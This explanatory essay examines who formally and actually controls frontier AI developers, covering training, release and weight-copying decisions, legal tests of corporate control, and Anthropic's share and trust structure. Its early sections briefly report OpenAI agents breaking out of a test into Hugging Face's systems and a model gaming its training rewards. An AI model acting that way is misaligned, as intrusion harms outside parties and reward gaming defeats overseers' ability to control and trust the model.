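# Who actually controls frontier AI development, and how to find out

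## What does it mean to control a frontier AI developer?

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability available at the time. Examples are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google DeepMind. Control over such a company can be formal or actual. Formal control is the power to make decisions that charters, share classes, statutes and appointments assign. Actual control is the ability to make a decision happen or to stop it, with or without formal power. A chief executive may well have both, but a director may have a vote she would never dare to use, and a supplier may be able to halt the work without having a vote.

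Control also varies with the decision. An investor who can block a merger may have no say over computer security. Three decisions matter most to anyone worried about what advanced AI could do: whether to begin or stop a large training run, whether to release or withdraw a model, and whether to copy or hand over its weights.

### The three decisions

Training is the computation that produces a model. The developer runs a huge body of text and other data through a network of adjustable numbers, using specialised chips to correct those numbers repeatedly until the network predicts the data well. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. The final numbers are the model's weights.

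All this takes compute, the chips and data centres on which developers train and run models. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks the industry, finds that the compute used for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training 3.5-fold. The largest AI data centres now approach a gigawatt of power, enough for roughly a million American homes. Poleg estimates in *The price of the frontier* that the most expensive training run so far cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023, though such estimates are rough. Runs are also getting longer, and Epoch AI expects them to reach about nine months, the longest that makes economic sense, by around 2027.

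Few people can start something of that size, but more can stop all or part of it. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. Decisions like these belong to a company's leaders. The same document also describes a more modest kind of stop. When a monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, describes this pause as automatic, but OpenAI's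 own text leaves it to people. A stop can also be partial. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), in February the company discarded three days of one training run after seeing signs that the model was gaming its rewards, then resumed from an earlier saved copy.

Releasing a model means letting outsiders use it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google usually keep the weights to themselves and let customers send requests over the internet through an API, so they can easily withdraw a model by cutting off access. Under the release procedure in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the result.

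The weights are files that can be copied without new training, and anyone with a copy and enough compute can run or alter the model. Some developers, including Meta, Mistral and Alibaba, publish their weights, and they cannot take a release back. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares closed and open models from the user's side. A customer of a closed model controls the prompt and the safeguards around it, but not the weights, the updates or the provider's logs. Someone who downloads open weights controls everything from then on, and can remove the model's safety training "in an afternoon".

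Copying also differs from training and release in that it can happen without a company decision, because a thief or a disloyal employee can do it. Among the security measures that Anthropic reported in August 2026 was a cut in the number of "human and automated accounts" with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data. A list of the accounts that can reach the weights, including those used by software, is a better guide to who actually controls copying than the company's charter.

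### Who decides on paper

In the usual account of a company, shareholders own it and elect a board of directors. The board chooses the chief executive and oversees the leadership, who hire and manage everyone else. Anthropic gave this account when it introduced its Long-Term Benefit Trust, the independent body that elects most of the company's directors through a special class of stock.

Owning shares in a company gives less control than the word "own" suggests. Shareholders elect directors and vote on fundamental changes such as a merger or a new charter, but they do not ordinarily vote on a training run. Some shareholders also have more votes than others, because a company can issue several classes of shares and attach votes to some and a claim on profits to others. Founders like this arrangement because it lets them raise money from investors and keep the final say. Of the 31 technology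 companies that listed in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Anthropic has five classes and sells one of them to the public.

OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must also serve a purpose besides profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed before selling shares to the public, describes a duty to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a stated public purpose, which is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This legal form lets directors turn down money, but it barely changes who makes that decision, because the public has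 no means of forcing them to. Only stockholders with at least 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth, can sue a company for neglecting its public purpose, according to a guide to the two companies' governance by jeanne-s (2026), and those stockholders have the most to lose if the suit succeeds.

### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains why the person with the right to decide often doesn't make the decision in practice. It calls the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority. For example, an outside examiner who first sees a doctoral thesis when it is finished has the formal authority to fail it, but will almost certainly pass it. In the paper's model, a boss and a subordinate must pick a project, and each puts effort into finding out which projects are good. The boss learns this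 with probability *E*, and the subordinate with probability *e*. A boss who knows the projects picks her own favourite. A boss who doesn't know them does best to accept whatever an informed subordinate proposes, provided their interests overlap somewhat, because a blind choice could turn out far worse. The subordinate's proposal therefore prevails with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*. If a board learns enough to judge one proposal in five, and the staff nine in ten, the staff in effect decide 72% of the time.

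Overload and urgency both shift real authority down the hierarchy, and both are common in AI development. No board can inform itself within OpenAI's 30-minute window. Sometimes nobody at any level knows enough to decide. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) recounts that OpenAI's engineers noticed some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but grasped its wider significance only after an audit in July. During those two months, whoever had the right to stop the agents knew too little to make much use of it.

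Aghion and Tirole mainly study control within a hierarchy. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) is more useful for understanding dealings between companies. It starts from the fact that no contract covers everything. Suppose a publisher orders a fixed number of copies from a printer, the book sells well, and the publisher wants another print run that the contract doesn't mention. The owner of the printing press decides whether to do it. Grossman and Hart call this a residual right of control, meaning the right to decide all uses of an asset except those the owner has signed away. They define ownership as having these rights, less any that a government or someone else has taken by force.

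AI developers depend on data centres, and they rent much of their compute from cloud providers, companies that own the machines and sell time on them over a network. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information, a technology news outlet, that Anthropic entered compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Such an agreement can set the number of chips, the price and the term. The cloud provider decides whatever the agreement doesn't cover, perhaps including which customer waits when a new building opens late.

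### Four kinds of power

"Deciding" covers at least four powers, and different parties can hold each of them over the same decision, such as whether to release a new OpenAI model.

The company's leadership can *initiate* a release by ordering staff to carry it out. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company, can *veto* it. Under the terms of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, as jeanne-s describes them, this committee may halt a release even when the company thinks the model is safe. It cannot order a release. The Foundation can also *remove the decider*, since it hires and fires the company's directors, who can dismiss the chief executive (they dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 and reinstated him within days). The supplier of the chips the model would run on can *make the decision impossible by withdrawing an input*, since the model cannot serve customers without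 chips even if its release has been approved.

Withdrawal is the power that company documents are least likely to reveal. Hart (2017) illustrates it in his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, with a power plant that settles next to a coal mine. Their contract fixes the quantity and price of coal but not its ash content, which nobody thought of at the time. Years later the mine can deliver ashy coal that burns badly and charge a high price to switch to a cleaner kind, because hauling coal from elsewhere would cost the plant even more. Economists call this hold-up, and the mine's owner can do it without a seat on the plant's board. The plant can escape by buying the mine, which lets it give the mine's manager orders and fire her if she disobeys. But the purchase achieves little if she is the only person who can run the mine, because she can still hold up the plant as an employee.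 AI researchers can have the same power, since a developer needs them as an input just as it needs chips.

These powers are not equally useful. A veto can block a decision but cannot set a direction, and a veto that a superior can overrule only causes a delay. OpenAI's on-call teams probably have this weaker kind of veto, since nothing in the published procedure prevents an executive from restarting what they paused. Removing a chief executive is slow and requires a successor whom the staff will follow. Withdrawing an input usually hurts the party that does it. For example, a cloud provider that cuts off a developer loses a large customer. Such a party may therefore use only the threat of withdrawal to get what it wants, and that threat may not appear in any record.

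A developer's executives make its routine decisions, but control is more scattered in a dispute, when a government can overrule them without holding shares or a board seat. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) reads Anthropic's safety policy as leaving the capability thresholds, risk reports, executive review and final deployment decision to the developer. Both companies' training pauses in the summer of 2026 were also their own choice. But on June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, and Anthropic shut both models off for all customers to be sure of complying, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access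 After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

Who controls the company depends on which decision is at issue and which power over it is meant. Amazon, for example, holds Anthropic stock that carries no votes except where the law requires them, but it is also one of Anthropic's cloud partners. It would appear to have almost no influence if judged by its votes, but would rank somewhere near the top if judged as a supplier.

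Rosenbacke and colleagues also conclude that frontier AI has no single centre of control, and that different parties build it, check it and can stop it. But they define control more strictly, as requiring identifiable people who can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and intervene in time, and who are held accountable if they fail to. This is a good standard for judging whether a company is properly controlled, but it is less useful for finding out who has power, because a thief with a copy of the weights can run the model without being accountable to anyone.

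### Whom a rule has to reach

The distinctions matter because a safety promise, a law or a treaty works only if it binds the people who can act. Promises are the weakest of the three because the people they restrain can often rewrite them. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that by August the company was rewriting it. The new version may well be stricter, but the old one could not have stopped OpenAI from loosening it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made a related complaint to Nolan about the summer's pauses, asking for "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

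A law can also miss its target if the people it binds are not the only ones with access to the model's weights. The June order worked because Anthropic had kept the weights and could cut customers off. If it had published them, the order would have done nothing about the copies already on other people's machines. Similarly, a law that puts duties on the board does not by itself restrain an engineer whose account can read the files.

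A government that agrees by treaty to limit training runs can regulate only on its own territory, while a developer may rent chips in several countries from companies based in others. To comply with the treaty, the government would need power over whoever operates the data centres as well as over the company that trains the model.

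## How do existing laws decide who controls a company?

Officials and accountants have long had to look beyond shareholdings to decide who controls a company. If a law applies to anyone holding at least 25% of a company, an investor can buy 24% and still exert control through loans, supply contracts or a friendly chairman. The Federal Reserve's *Control and Divestiture Proceedings* (2020) explains that the US Congress widened the legal definition of control in banking in 1970 because investors could stay below the numerical thresholds and still direct a bank's policy.

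Merger law, accounting, US banking and US defence contracting each have a test for who controls a company. The tests serve different purposes, so they can give different results on the same facts. For example, they could differ on whether a hypothetical cloud company controls a frontier developer if it owns 14% of the developer in non-voting shares, supplies 40% of its compute and has no seat on its board.

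### Merger law

Competition authorities review mergers to stop companies from gaining power over a market by absorbing rivals, suppliers or customers. They must first decide whether a deal joins two companies at all. In the UK this falls to the Competition and Markets Authority, or CMA, whose 2025 guidance sets out three levels of control:

- A *controlling interest*, or legal control, generally means more than half of the votes.
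- *De facto control* is the ability to determine a company's policy without a majority, for example because few other shareholders turn up to vote.
- *Material influence* is the ability to sway that policy materially, including the budget, the business plan and senior appointments.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority only has to prove that an investor could use its influence over a company, not that it has. Several investors can have material influence over the same company, even if another shareholder owns a controlling interest.

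An investor with more than 25% of the votes usually has material influence, because it can block special resolutions, the shareholder votes a UK company needs for its most important decisions. Below that level, the CMA looks for other sources of influence, such as board seats, industry expertise or loans, and it has rarely found material influence below 15%. A supply contract can also give an investor material influence. The CMA asks whether the company must buy much of an important input from the investor, whether it could readily buy elsewhere, and whether the investor could threaten to cut off supply over a disagreement about policy. This is the hold-up problem in Hart's coal mine example. The CMA must also show that the company's dependence gives the investor influence over strategic decisions.

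The CMA can demand documents and testimony, and can fine a company up to 1% of its worldwide turnover for refusing. But it can review a deal only if the acquired business has UK turnover above £100 million or the deal meets one of two alternative tests, which are based largely on the companies' share of UK supply. It can refer a completed deal for an in-depth investigation only within four months of the deal becoming public.

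The European Union sets a higher threshold, "decisive influence". Many other merger regimes use the same threshold, according to the law firm Willkie in *Government proposes reset of the UK's competition regime* (2026). An investor has decisive influence if it can determine a company's strategic decisions or veto them. A minority stake can qualify if it comes with a veto over the budget or the choice of senior managers.

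The invented cloud company has no votes and no director, so a UK case would depend on the compute it supplies. The CMA gives no figure for how much of an input a company can supply before it has material influence. The closest real case is Google's partnership with Anthropic. According to the CMA, Google held non-voting shares and notes convertible into more non-voting shares, supplied compute on a non-exclusive basis, and had a right to be consulted on significant business issues. The CMA found no material influence, which the law firm Weil attributes mainly to Anthropic's freedom to buy compute and distribute its models elsewhere. The invented partnership would probably fall outside UK merger law for the same reason, and more clearly outside EU merger law.

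### Accounting

When one company controls another, accountants combine the two in a single set of accounts. This consolidation stops a group from hiding debts in companies it runs but does not own. Under the international standard, IFRS 10, an investor must consolidate a company if it has power over the activities that most affect the company's returns, a share in the gains and losses, and the ability to use that power to change them. The standard sets no minimum percentage of ownership. A veto that only protects the investor's money does not count as power.

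US accountants first check whether the company is a *variable interest entity*, roughly one whose shareholders have put in too little money to sustain it or lack the usual powers and risks of owners. The US standard-setter wrote these rules in 2003, after the energy company Enron had used lightly funded partnerships to keep debts off its books. Votes are a poor guide to who controls such an entity, so the company that consolidates it is the one that directs the activities that most affect its economic performance and also stands to bear losses or receive benefits large enough to matter. For other companies, the company that holds a majority of the votes usually consolidates.

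At a frontier developer, the activities that matter most presumably include choosing which models to train, pricing them and raising money. The cloud company would direct none of these activities, though it would share in the gains. Under IFRS 10, a company's dependence on a supplier does not give the supplier power over it unless the supplier also has other rights. The cloud company would therefore almost certainly not consolidate the developer.

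The investor's own managers make this judgement from contracts and company charters, and its auditor checks it. If the investor is listed in the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission can question their judgement and subpoena records. Only one investor can consolidate a given company on these grounds, and if several parties share power over it, none of them consolidates it. A developer that no other company consolidates may still depend heavily on its partners.

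### US banking

The Federal Reserve regulates who controls banks to keep banking separate from commerce and to ensure that whoever controls a bank can run it safely. By statute, a company controls a bank if it has at least 25% of any class of voting shares, can elect a majority of the directors, or exercises a "controlling influence" over management or policies. The Federal Reserve interprets "controlling influence" broadly. An investor can have it without getting its way on any important matter, and one court held that "the mere potential for manipulation of a bank" was enough.

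This left investors with between 5% and 25% of the votes unsure where they stood. In 2020 the Federal Reserve published a set of presumptions that combine votes with other ties. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Rebuttable presumptions of control of a company* (2021) contains a sliding scale for business dealings:

| Investor's share of any class of votes | Business ties that lead the Federal Reserve to presume control |
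|---|---|
| 5% or more | 10% of the bank's annual revenues or expenses |
| 10% or more | 5% |
| 15% or more | 2% |

An investor with 5% of the votes is also presumed to control the bank if its representatives fill a quarter of the board, and an investor with 15% is presumed to control it if its representative chairs the board. Even an investor with no votes is presumed to control the bank if it owns a third of the total equity, manages the bank under contract, or consolidates it under US accounting rules.

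When the Federal Reserve makes a preliminary finding of control, the investor has 30 days to offer a plan to end the relationship, apply for approval, or contest the finding. An investor that contests the finding can have a hearing if important facts are in dispute. The Federal Reserve can then order the investor to end the relationship. The law firm Goodwin (2020) reports that such proceedings are rare because investors treat the presumptions as firm limits and design their deals to stay below them.

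If the developer were a bank, the Federal Reserve would presume that the cloud company did not control it. The cloud company has no votes, so the sliding scale does not apply to it, and its 14% of the equity is well short of a third. If the same shares carried votes, the Federal Reserve would presume control once the cloud company's sales to the developer reached 5% of the developer's expenses. Since the cloud company supplies 40% of the compute, its sales would reach that level if compute made up just an eighth of those expenses, assuming that all suppliers charge similar prices.

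### US defence contracting

A company that needs access to classified information must obtain a security clearance for itself as well as for its staff. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, part of the US Defense Department, first checks whether the company is under foreign ownership, control or influence. The test is whether a foreign interest has the power to direct or decide matters in a way that could expose classified information or harm classified work. As in UK merger law, this power counts even if it has not been used.

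The company fills in a questionnaire, Standard Form 328. It must report any foreign holder of 5% or more of any class of its shares, voting or non-voting. Other questions cover foreign directors, debts, contracts and income, and the last covers any other way foreigners could influence the company. The agency can refuse or withdraw the clearance, and a false answer is a federal crime.

The remedies depend on the degree of influence. If a foreign minority investor has no right to a board seat, a board resolution excluding it from classified matters may be enough. A foreign owner with real control may have to hand its votes to government-approved US citizens. The agency can therefore act on partial influence without deciding whether it amounts to control.

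An American cloud company would not concern the agency. If the cloud company were foreign, the developer would have to report both the stake and the compute contract. A board resolution might deal with the stake, but the agency could ask for further safeguards if classified work ran on the cloud company's machines.

### Where the answers differ

The partnership as described would probably pass all four tests without a finding of control. Small changes to it have very different effects:

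| Change to the partnership | UK merger law: material influence? | Accounting: consolidation? | Federal Reserve: presumed control? | US defence review: foreign influence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 14% carries votes | Possibly | No | Yes, if sales reach 5% of expenses | Does not apply |
| The cloud company supplies all the compute, still without votes | Quite possibly | Probably not | No | Does not apply |
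| The cloud company is foreign | No change | No change | No change | Yes, the developer must report it |

The second row is the most troubling for AI. The Federal Reserve has the most careful method for adding up small ties, but a developer's sole supplier would not trigger any part of its sliding scale if the supplier held no votes. The Federal Reserve can still find control based on other facts, though it says it generally does not expect to. UK officials can give such a supplier more weight because they consider the whole relationship and don't have to start from votes.

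### How AI partnerships fared

Between December 2023 and March 2025, the CMA examined five deals between large technology companies and AI developers. It found that Microsoft had no material influence over the French developer Mistral and that Google had none over Anthropic. In *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), it found that the deal failed the size tests, so it did not decide whether Amazon had material influence. In its deal with the start-up Inflection, Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff and licensed the technology. The CMA treated this deal as a merger but cleared it because Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much.

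The fifth case was Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. According to Macfarlanes' *Open and shut*, the CMA found that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not since gained de facto control, and the time limit for reviewing the 2019 change had long passed.

Vaithyanathan (2026), in *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure*, counts eight transactions that authorities in four jurisdictions have reviewed since late 2023. The authorities placed nearly all of them outside merger law. She argues that this is because they look for a discrete acquisition of control, while power over AI developers builds up through minority stakes, compute agreements and access to boards. Each of these can stay below the threshold, and no authority reviews their combined effect. A supplier may also learn a rival's technical plans through billing and board access, and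 a young developer's early choice of infrastructure becomes hard to reverse.

Her one exception comes from Brazil, where the competition authority ordered a review of the Microsoft–Inflection deal even though it fell below the revenue thresholds for mandatory notification. The authority used a discretionary power in Article 88(7) of Brazil's Competition Law because it considered the deal to have the economic substance of an ordinary acquisition.

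Vaithyanathan is right that nobody reviews the accumulated influence, but the deals fell "outside merger law" for several different reasons. The CMA found too little influence in the Mistral and Google cases. Amazon's deal was too small by UK measures, and Microsoft's influence over OpenAI passed the lowest threshold years before anyone examined it. A broader definition of control would not have brought the Amazon or OpenAI case under review. In the Brazilian case, Article 88(7) let the authority set aside a revenue threshold for a deal that was close to a takeover and that the UK had already reviewed under its ordinary rules. The case therefore does not show that such discretion can extend to a minority stake combined with a compute contract.

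Some influence also escapes review because officials don't know about it. The CMA learned of Google's consultation rights only in April 2024, while it was investigating Amazon. The rights were in an unpublished side letter that Google and Anthropic had first signed in October 2022.

### Would a wider test be worth it?

In Article 19's *AI Partnership CSO Submission to CMA* (2024), civil-society groups urged the CMA to open full first-stage investigations into three of the partnerships. They argued that the technology companies had structured them to avoid scrutiny. CCIA (2024), an association of technology companies, opposed a review of Amazon's deal. It warned about the effect on investors in growing technology firms and pointed out that the CMA had counted more than 300 competitors in foundation models, the general-purpose models that AI products run on.

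The investors' objection is serious, and Vaithyanathan concedes its main point, that a test broad enough to identify dispersed influence would also catch ordinary investment. AI start-ups need both money and compute, and one company often provides both. If a 14% stake and a supply contract together counted as control, many funding rounds would need clearance, and the smallest developers would find the delay hardest to bear. Weil found that the companies in the four UK cases that ended without jurisdiction had first spent between two and fifteen months under investigation. The CMA's staff already consider more than 1,000 transactions a year, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Banks and investors similarly objected that the Federal Reserve's thresholds would discourage investment in technology start-ups. The Federal Reserve largely kept the thresholds because they followed its existing practice.

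A precise list of forbidden combinations, like the Federal Reserve's, would remove the uncertainty for most investors. But Goodwin's account of bank investors suggests that those determined to evade the rules could use the list to see exactly what to leave out. An open-ended test is harder to evade, but it leaves investors less able to plan.

The UK is moving towards a closed list of criteria for deciding when one company has material influence over another. The government proposed the list in *Refining our competition regime*, as part of its plans to make it clearer which mergers the CMA can investigate. UK Private Capital, which represents investors, wanted ministers to consider replacing the material influence test with the EU's decisive influence test. The CMA supported most of the government's proposals. The King's Speech of May 2026 included a Competition Reform Bill to advance the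 reforms, though in late October the government was still analysing responses to its consultation.

Separating reporting from approval, as the defence questionnaire does, would be less burdensome. The law could require a developer to tell an authority about any large investor that also supplies much of the developer's compute, but let the deal go ahead without permission. If such a duty had covered side letters in 2022, the CMA could have learned of Google's rights eighteen months sooner.

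## What do shares, board seats and trusts settle?

Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, and its prospectus gives an unusually detailed account of who formally controls a frontier developer. At most companies, an investor who buys more shares gets more of the profits, more votes and more say over the board. Anthropic has separated these rights. Amazon has one of the largest claims on the profits but no ordinary vote. The seven co-founders control the shareholder vote, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses most of the directors.

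### Five classes of shares

Anthropic set out the following terms in October and left them unchanged in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before trading began.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, co-founders and others | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
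| F | A company that belongs to the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

The general vote covers matters put to all stockholders, such as shareholder proposals and the election of directors the trust doesn't choose. Class A shares together carry the other 49.9% of that vote. According to the prospectus, Class A holders usually cannot change the outcome "regardless of how they vote".

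Founders of other technology companies often keep control through shares with extra votes, and their control shrinks if they sell too many, but Class F's percentage is fixed. On November 17 Anthropic planned to offer 825 million Class A shares. When the sale closed on November 20, it had sold 1.127 billion, including extra shares that the underwriting banks had an option to buy (Anthropic, 2026). The larger sale did not reduce the founders' 50.1%.

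The founders can also keep their majority of the general vote after giving away most of their Anthropic stock. Lichtenberg's figures from the prospectus imply that the seven together own roughly a tenth of the company, with about 240 million Class A shares each. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. If they all do so, they will own around 2% of the company and still have more than half of the general vote. A co-founder can give away as much as 98% of their equity and still have a say in how the founders' company votes.

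The seven decide by majority how to vote the Class F share. If they can't reach a majority, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so the Class A majority decides. A deadlock could happen only if someone abstained or left, because seven yes-or-no votes can't tie. The share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven still at the company. After that, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the filing, the board will divide into three groups of similar size whose members serve three-year terms. A hostile investor who bought most of the Class A stock would then need years to replace every director open to a general vote, and still could not replace the trust's directors.

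### The partners' stakes and the charities' votes

*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic's stock after the public sale and Google owned 13.4%, before the banks' extra shares diluted both slightly. Both companies hold Class N stock, which carries no ordinary vote. The seven companies, including Google, that bought another $26 billion of stock privately alongside the public sale also hold Class N.

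The exception for votes that the law requires is narrow. Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, generally gives a class of shares a vote on any charter amendment that would damage that class's rights. Amazon might therefore be able to resist such a change to Class N, but it has no vote on the choice of chief executive. Class N stock generally converts into Class A when a partner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer, so if Amazon sold its stake to a pension fund, the fund would have votes that Amazon lacked.

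Contracts also limit how much the two largest partners may own. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports a cap of 12% for Amazon. Google's cap is 14.99%. Amazon's cap seems to conflict with its 14.6% stake. That stake is a percentage of stock already issued, but the cap may be a percentage of a larger total that includes employees' stock options and other stock not yet issued. The larger total would have to exceed the issued stock by about 22% for both figures to be right. The cap might also exempt some of Amazon's shares, such as those it received when its loan notes converted at the IPO. Because of this discrepancy, a partner's holding can't be reliably inferred from its cap.

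Rijo also found that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, votes the shares of two charities by proxy, an authorisation to vote stock that someone else owns. These votes make no difference while the founders agree, because the Class F share wins every general vote without them. They could matter if the founders deadlock, when the Class A votes decide, or after the Class F share is gone. Anyone studying Anthropic's register of owners would need to know about the proxies to count the charities' votes with Amodei's own.

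### What the trust can do

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* presents the trust as a remedy for the weak accountability of public benefit corporations. The trust is meant to give directors the "accountability and incentives" to balance profit against the company's public purpose when the consequences reach far beyond the company.

The trust elects four of the seven directors, although one of the four needs an additional approval. The general vote elects the other three. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), before the IPO the ordinary shareholders elected Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, while investors who held voting preferred stock elected Yasmin Razavi. The founders' share now controls all three seats, so outside investors have lost the one they could fill, while the trust has kept its four.

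Anthropic's trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to the prospectus cited in Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). They can advise the company and can choose or remove directors, who supervise the executives. To prevent the release of a model, the trustees would have to persuade their directors to act, or replace them with people who would. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as able to stop company decisions, which is true only in this indirect sense.

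They need to hear about the decision in time to do so. Under the charter in force before the IPO, as loops describes it, Anthropic had to notify the trust before taking certain actions, including transferring a sufficiently capable model. This is the closest thing in Anthropic's share structure to a rule about who may hand over the weights. It gives the trustees notice but no veto, and it would not give them advance notice of a theft.

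The trustees choose their successors by majority vote and serve one-year terms, renewable without limit. They own no stock in the company, as Anthropic noted when Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman, joined them in June 2026. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported another appointment in October, which left one of the five seats empty. The other two trustees are Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees' careers lend his view some support, since none of the four is known mainly for work on AI safety, although Anthropic lists it first among the kinds of expertise trustees should have.

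Trustees must also notify the board's nominating and governance committee before they appoint a new trustee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors on such a committee, but it exempts "controlled companies", and the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic one. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, one of its founders, on the committee. The notice gives her time to object to a new trustee but doesn't let her block the appointment.

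### Who can overrule the trust?

The strength of Anthropic's trust depends on how hard it is to abolish. The rules for abolishing it have changed since Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, and some of the public argument about them is about outdated versions.

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the trust's designers, listed three ways to change the trust or its rights. The trustees could agree to a change with the stockholders, or with the directors until the trust gained the power to elect most of the board. A supermajority of the stockholders, well over half, could also make a change without the trustees' consent. The designers called this last route "a kind of failsafe" that protects stockholders from the trustees, and argued that such a new arrangement needed some flexibility. Trustees choose their own successors,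 so without the failsafe nobody outside the trust could correct them if they became foolish or corrupt.

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay published before the trust had its board majority, drew the opposite conclusion from the failsafe. If enough stockholders could rewrite the trust, the trustees could act only as far as the stockholders allowed. The trust's power therefore depended on how large the supermajority had to be and who held the stock. The essay also raised concerns about a provision that lets the company and certain groups of long-standing stockholders enforce the trust agreement. That provision is probably less alarming than the failsafe, since a lawsuit to enforce an agreement succeeds only if somebody has broken it.

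Loops did not find the override in the charter as it stood in early October 2026. The charter allowed Anthropic to convert the trust's shares into ordinary stock only if the trust and supermajorities of several classes of stock agreed. Loops concluded that any power to dissolve the trust without its consent must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. In June, Fortune (2026) had reported on a paper that judged Anthropic's design better than OpenAI's. According to the paper, the key difference was that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the trust.

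The IPO changed who would have to agree to overrule the trust. Mowshowitz reads the October prospectus as letting the founders do so if the employees join them. This fits Business Standard's earlier report, *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), that the company planned to give staff a special class of stock to break ties on some issues. Outside investors can no longer overrule the trust by themselves in any ballot that uses the general vote, because they have at most 49.9% of that vote, which is short of a majority, let alone a supermajority.

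The critics were therefore right that others could override the trustees, but "powerless" is too strong. The trust now elects four directors, and neither a hostile fund nor Amazon can get rid of it by buying stock. Its protection against the founders is weaker. If the trust's directors dismissed Dario Amodei over a safety dispute, the other founders might well take his side, and the trust's survival would then depend on the staff. Employees may side with the trustees, particularly if many joined Anthropic for its stated mission. But executives decide whom to hire, so over time they also decide who holds Class E stock.

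Someone could also acquire the Class T share, or it could cease to exist. KSL reports that Anthropic has provided for both possibilities. Even if someone with no commitment to Anthropic's mission acquired the share, the charter's public benefit provisions would still bind the company's directors, but they would owe their seats to the new holder.

### Measuring voting power

The percentage of votes someone holds is a poor guide to whether they can decide a ballot. A *voting power index* measures how often a voter can change the result. Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik published one in 1954. The lawyer John Banzhaf published another in 1965, which is easier to calculate.

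Suppose three investors hold 40%, 35% and 25% of a company's votes, and a proposal needs more than half. Call them Ana, Ben and Cleo. To find the Banzhaf index, list every group that could pass the proposal:

- Ana and Ben (75%)
- Ana and Cleo (65%)
- Ben and Cleo (60%)
- All three (100%)

A voter is *critical* to a group if the group would lose without that voter. In each pair, both members are critical because neither could pass the proposal alone. In the group of three, nobody is critical because any two can win without the third. Each investor is therefore critical twice, out of six times in total, and has a third of the power. Cleo has as much power as Ana, despite having little more than half as many votes.

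The Shapley–Shubik index measures how often each voter turns a losing group into a winning one when voters join in favour one at a time, counting every possible order. Three investors can join in six orders. Here the second to join always completes the majority, and each investor comes second in two of the six orders, so each again scores a third.

Banzhaf's work came out of a case in Nassau County, New York. In 1964 the six members of the county board held 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2 votes, and a measure needed 58 to pass. Any two of the three members with the most votes could pass a measure, but one of them plus the other three members had at most 56 votes. So the member for North Hempstead, who cast 21 votes, almost a fifth of the total, could never affect the result.

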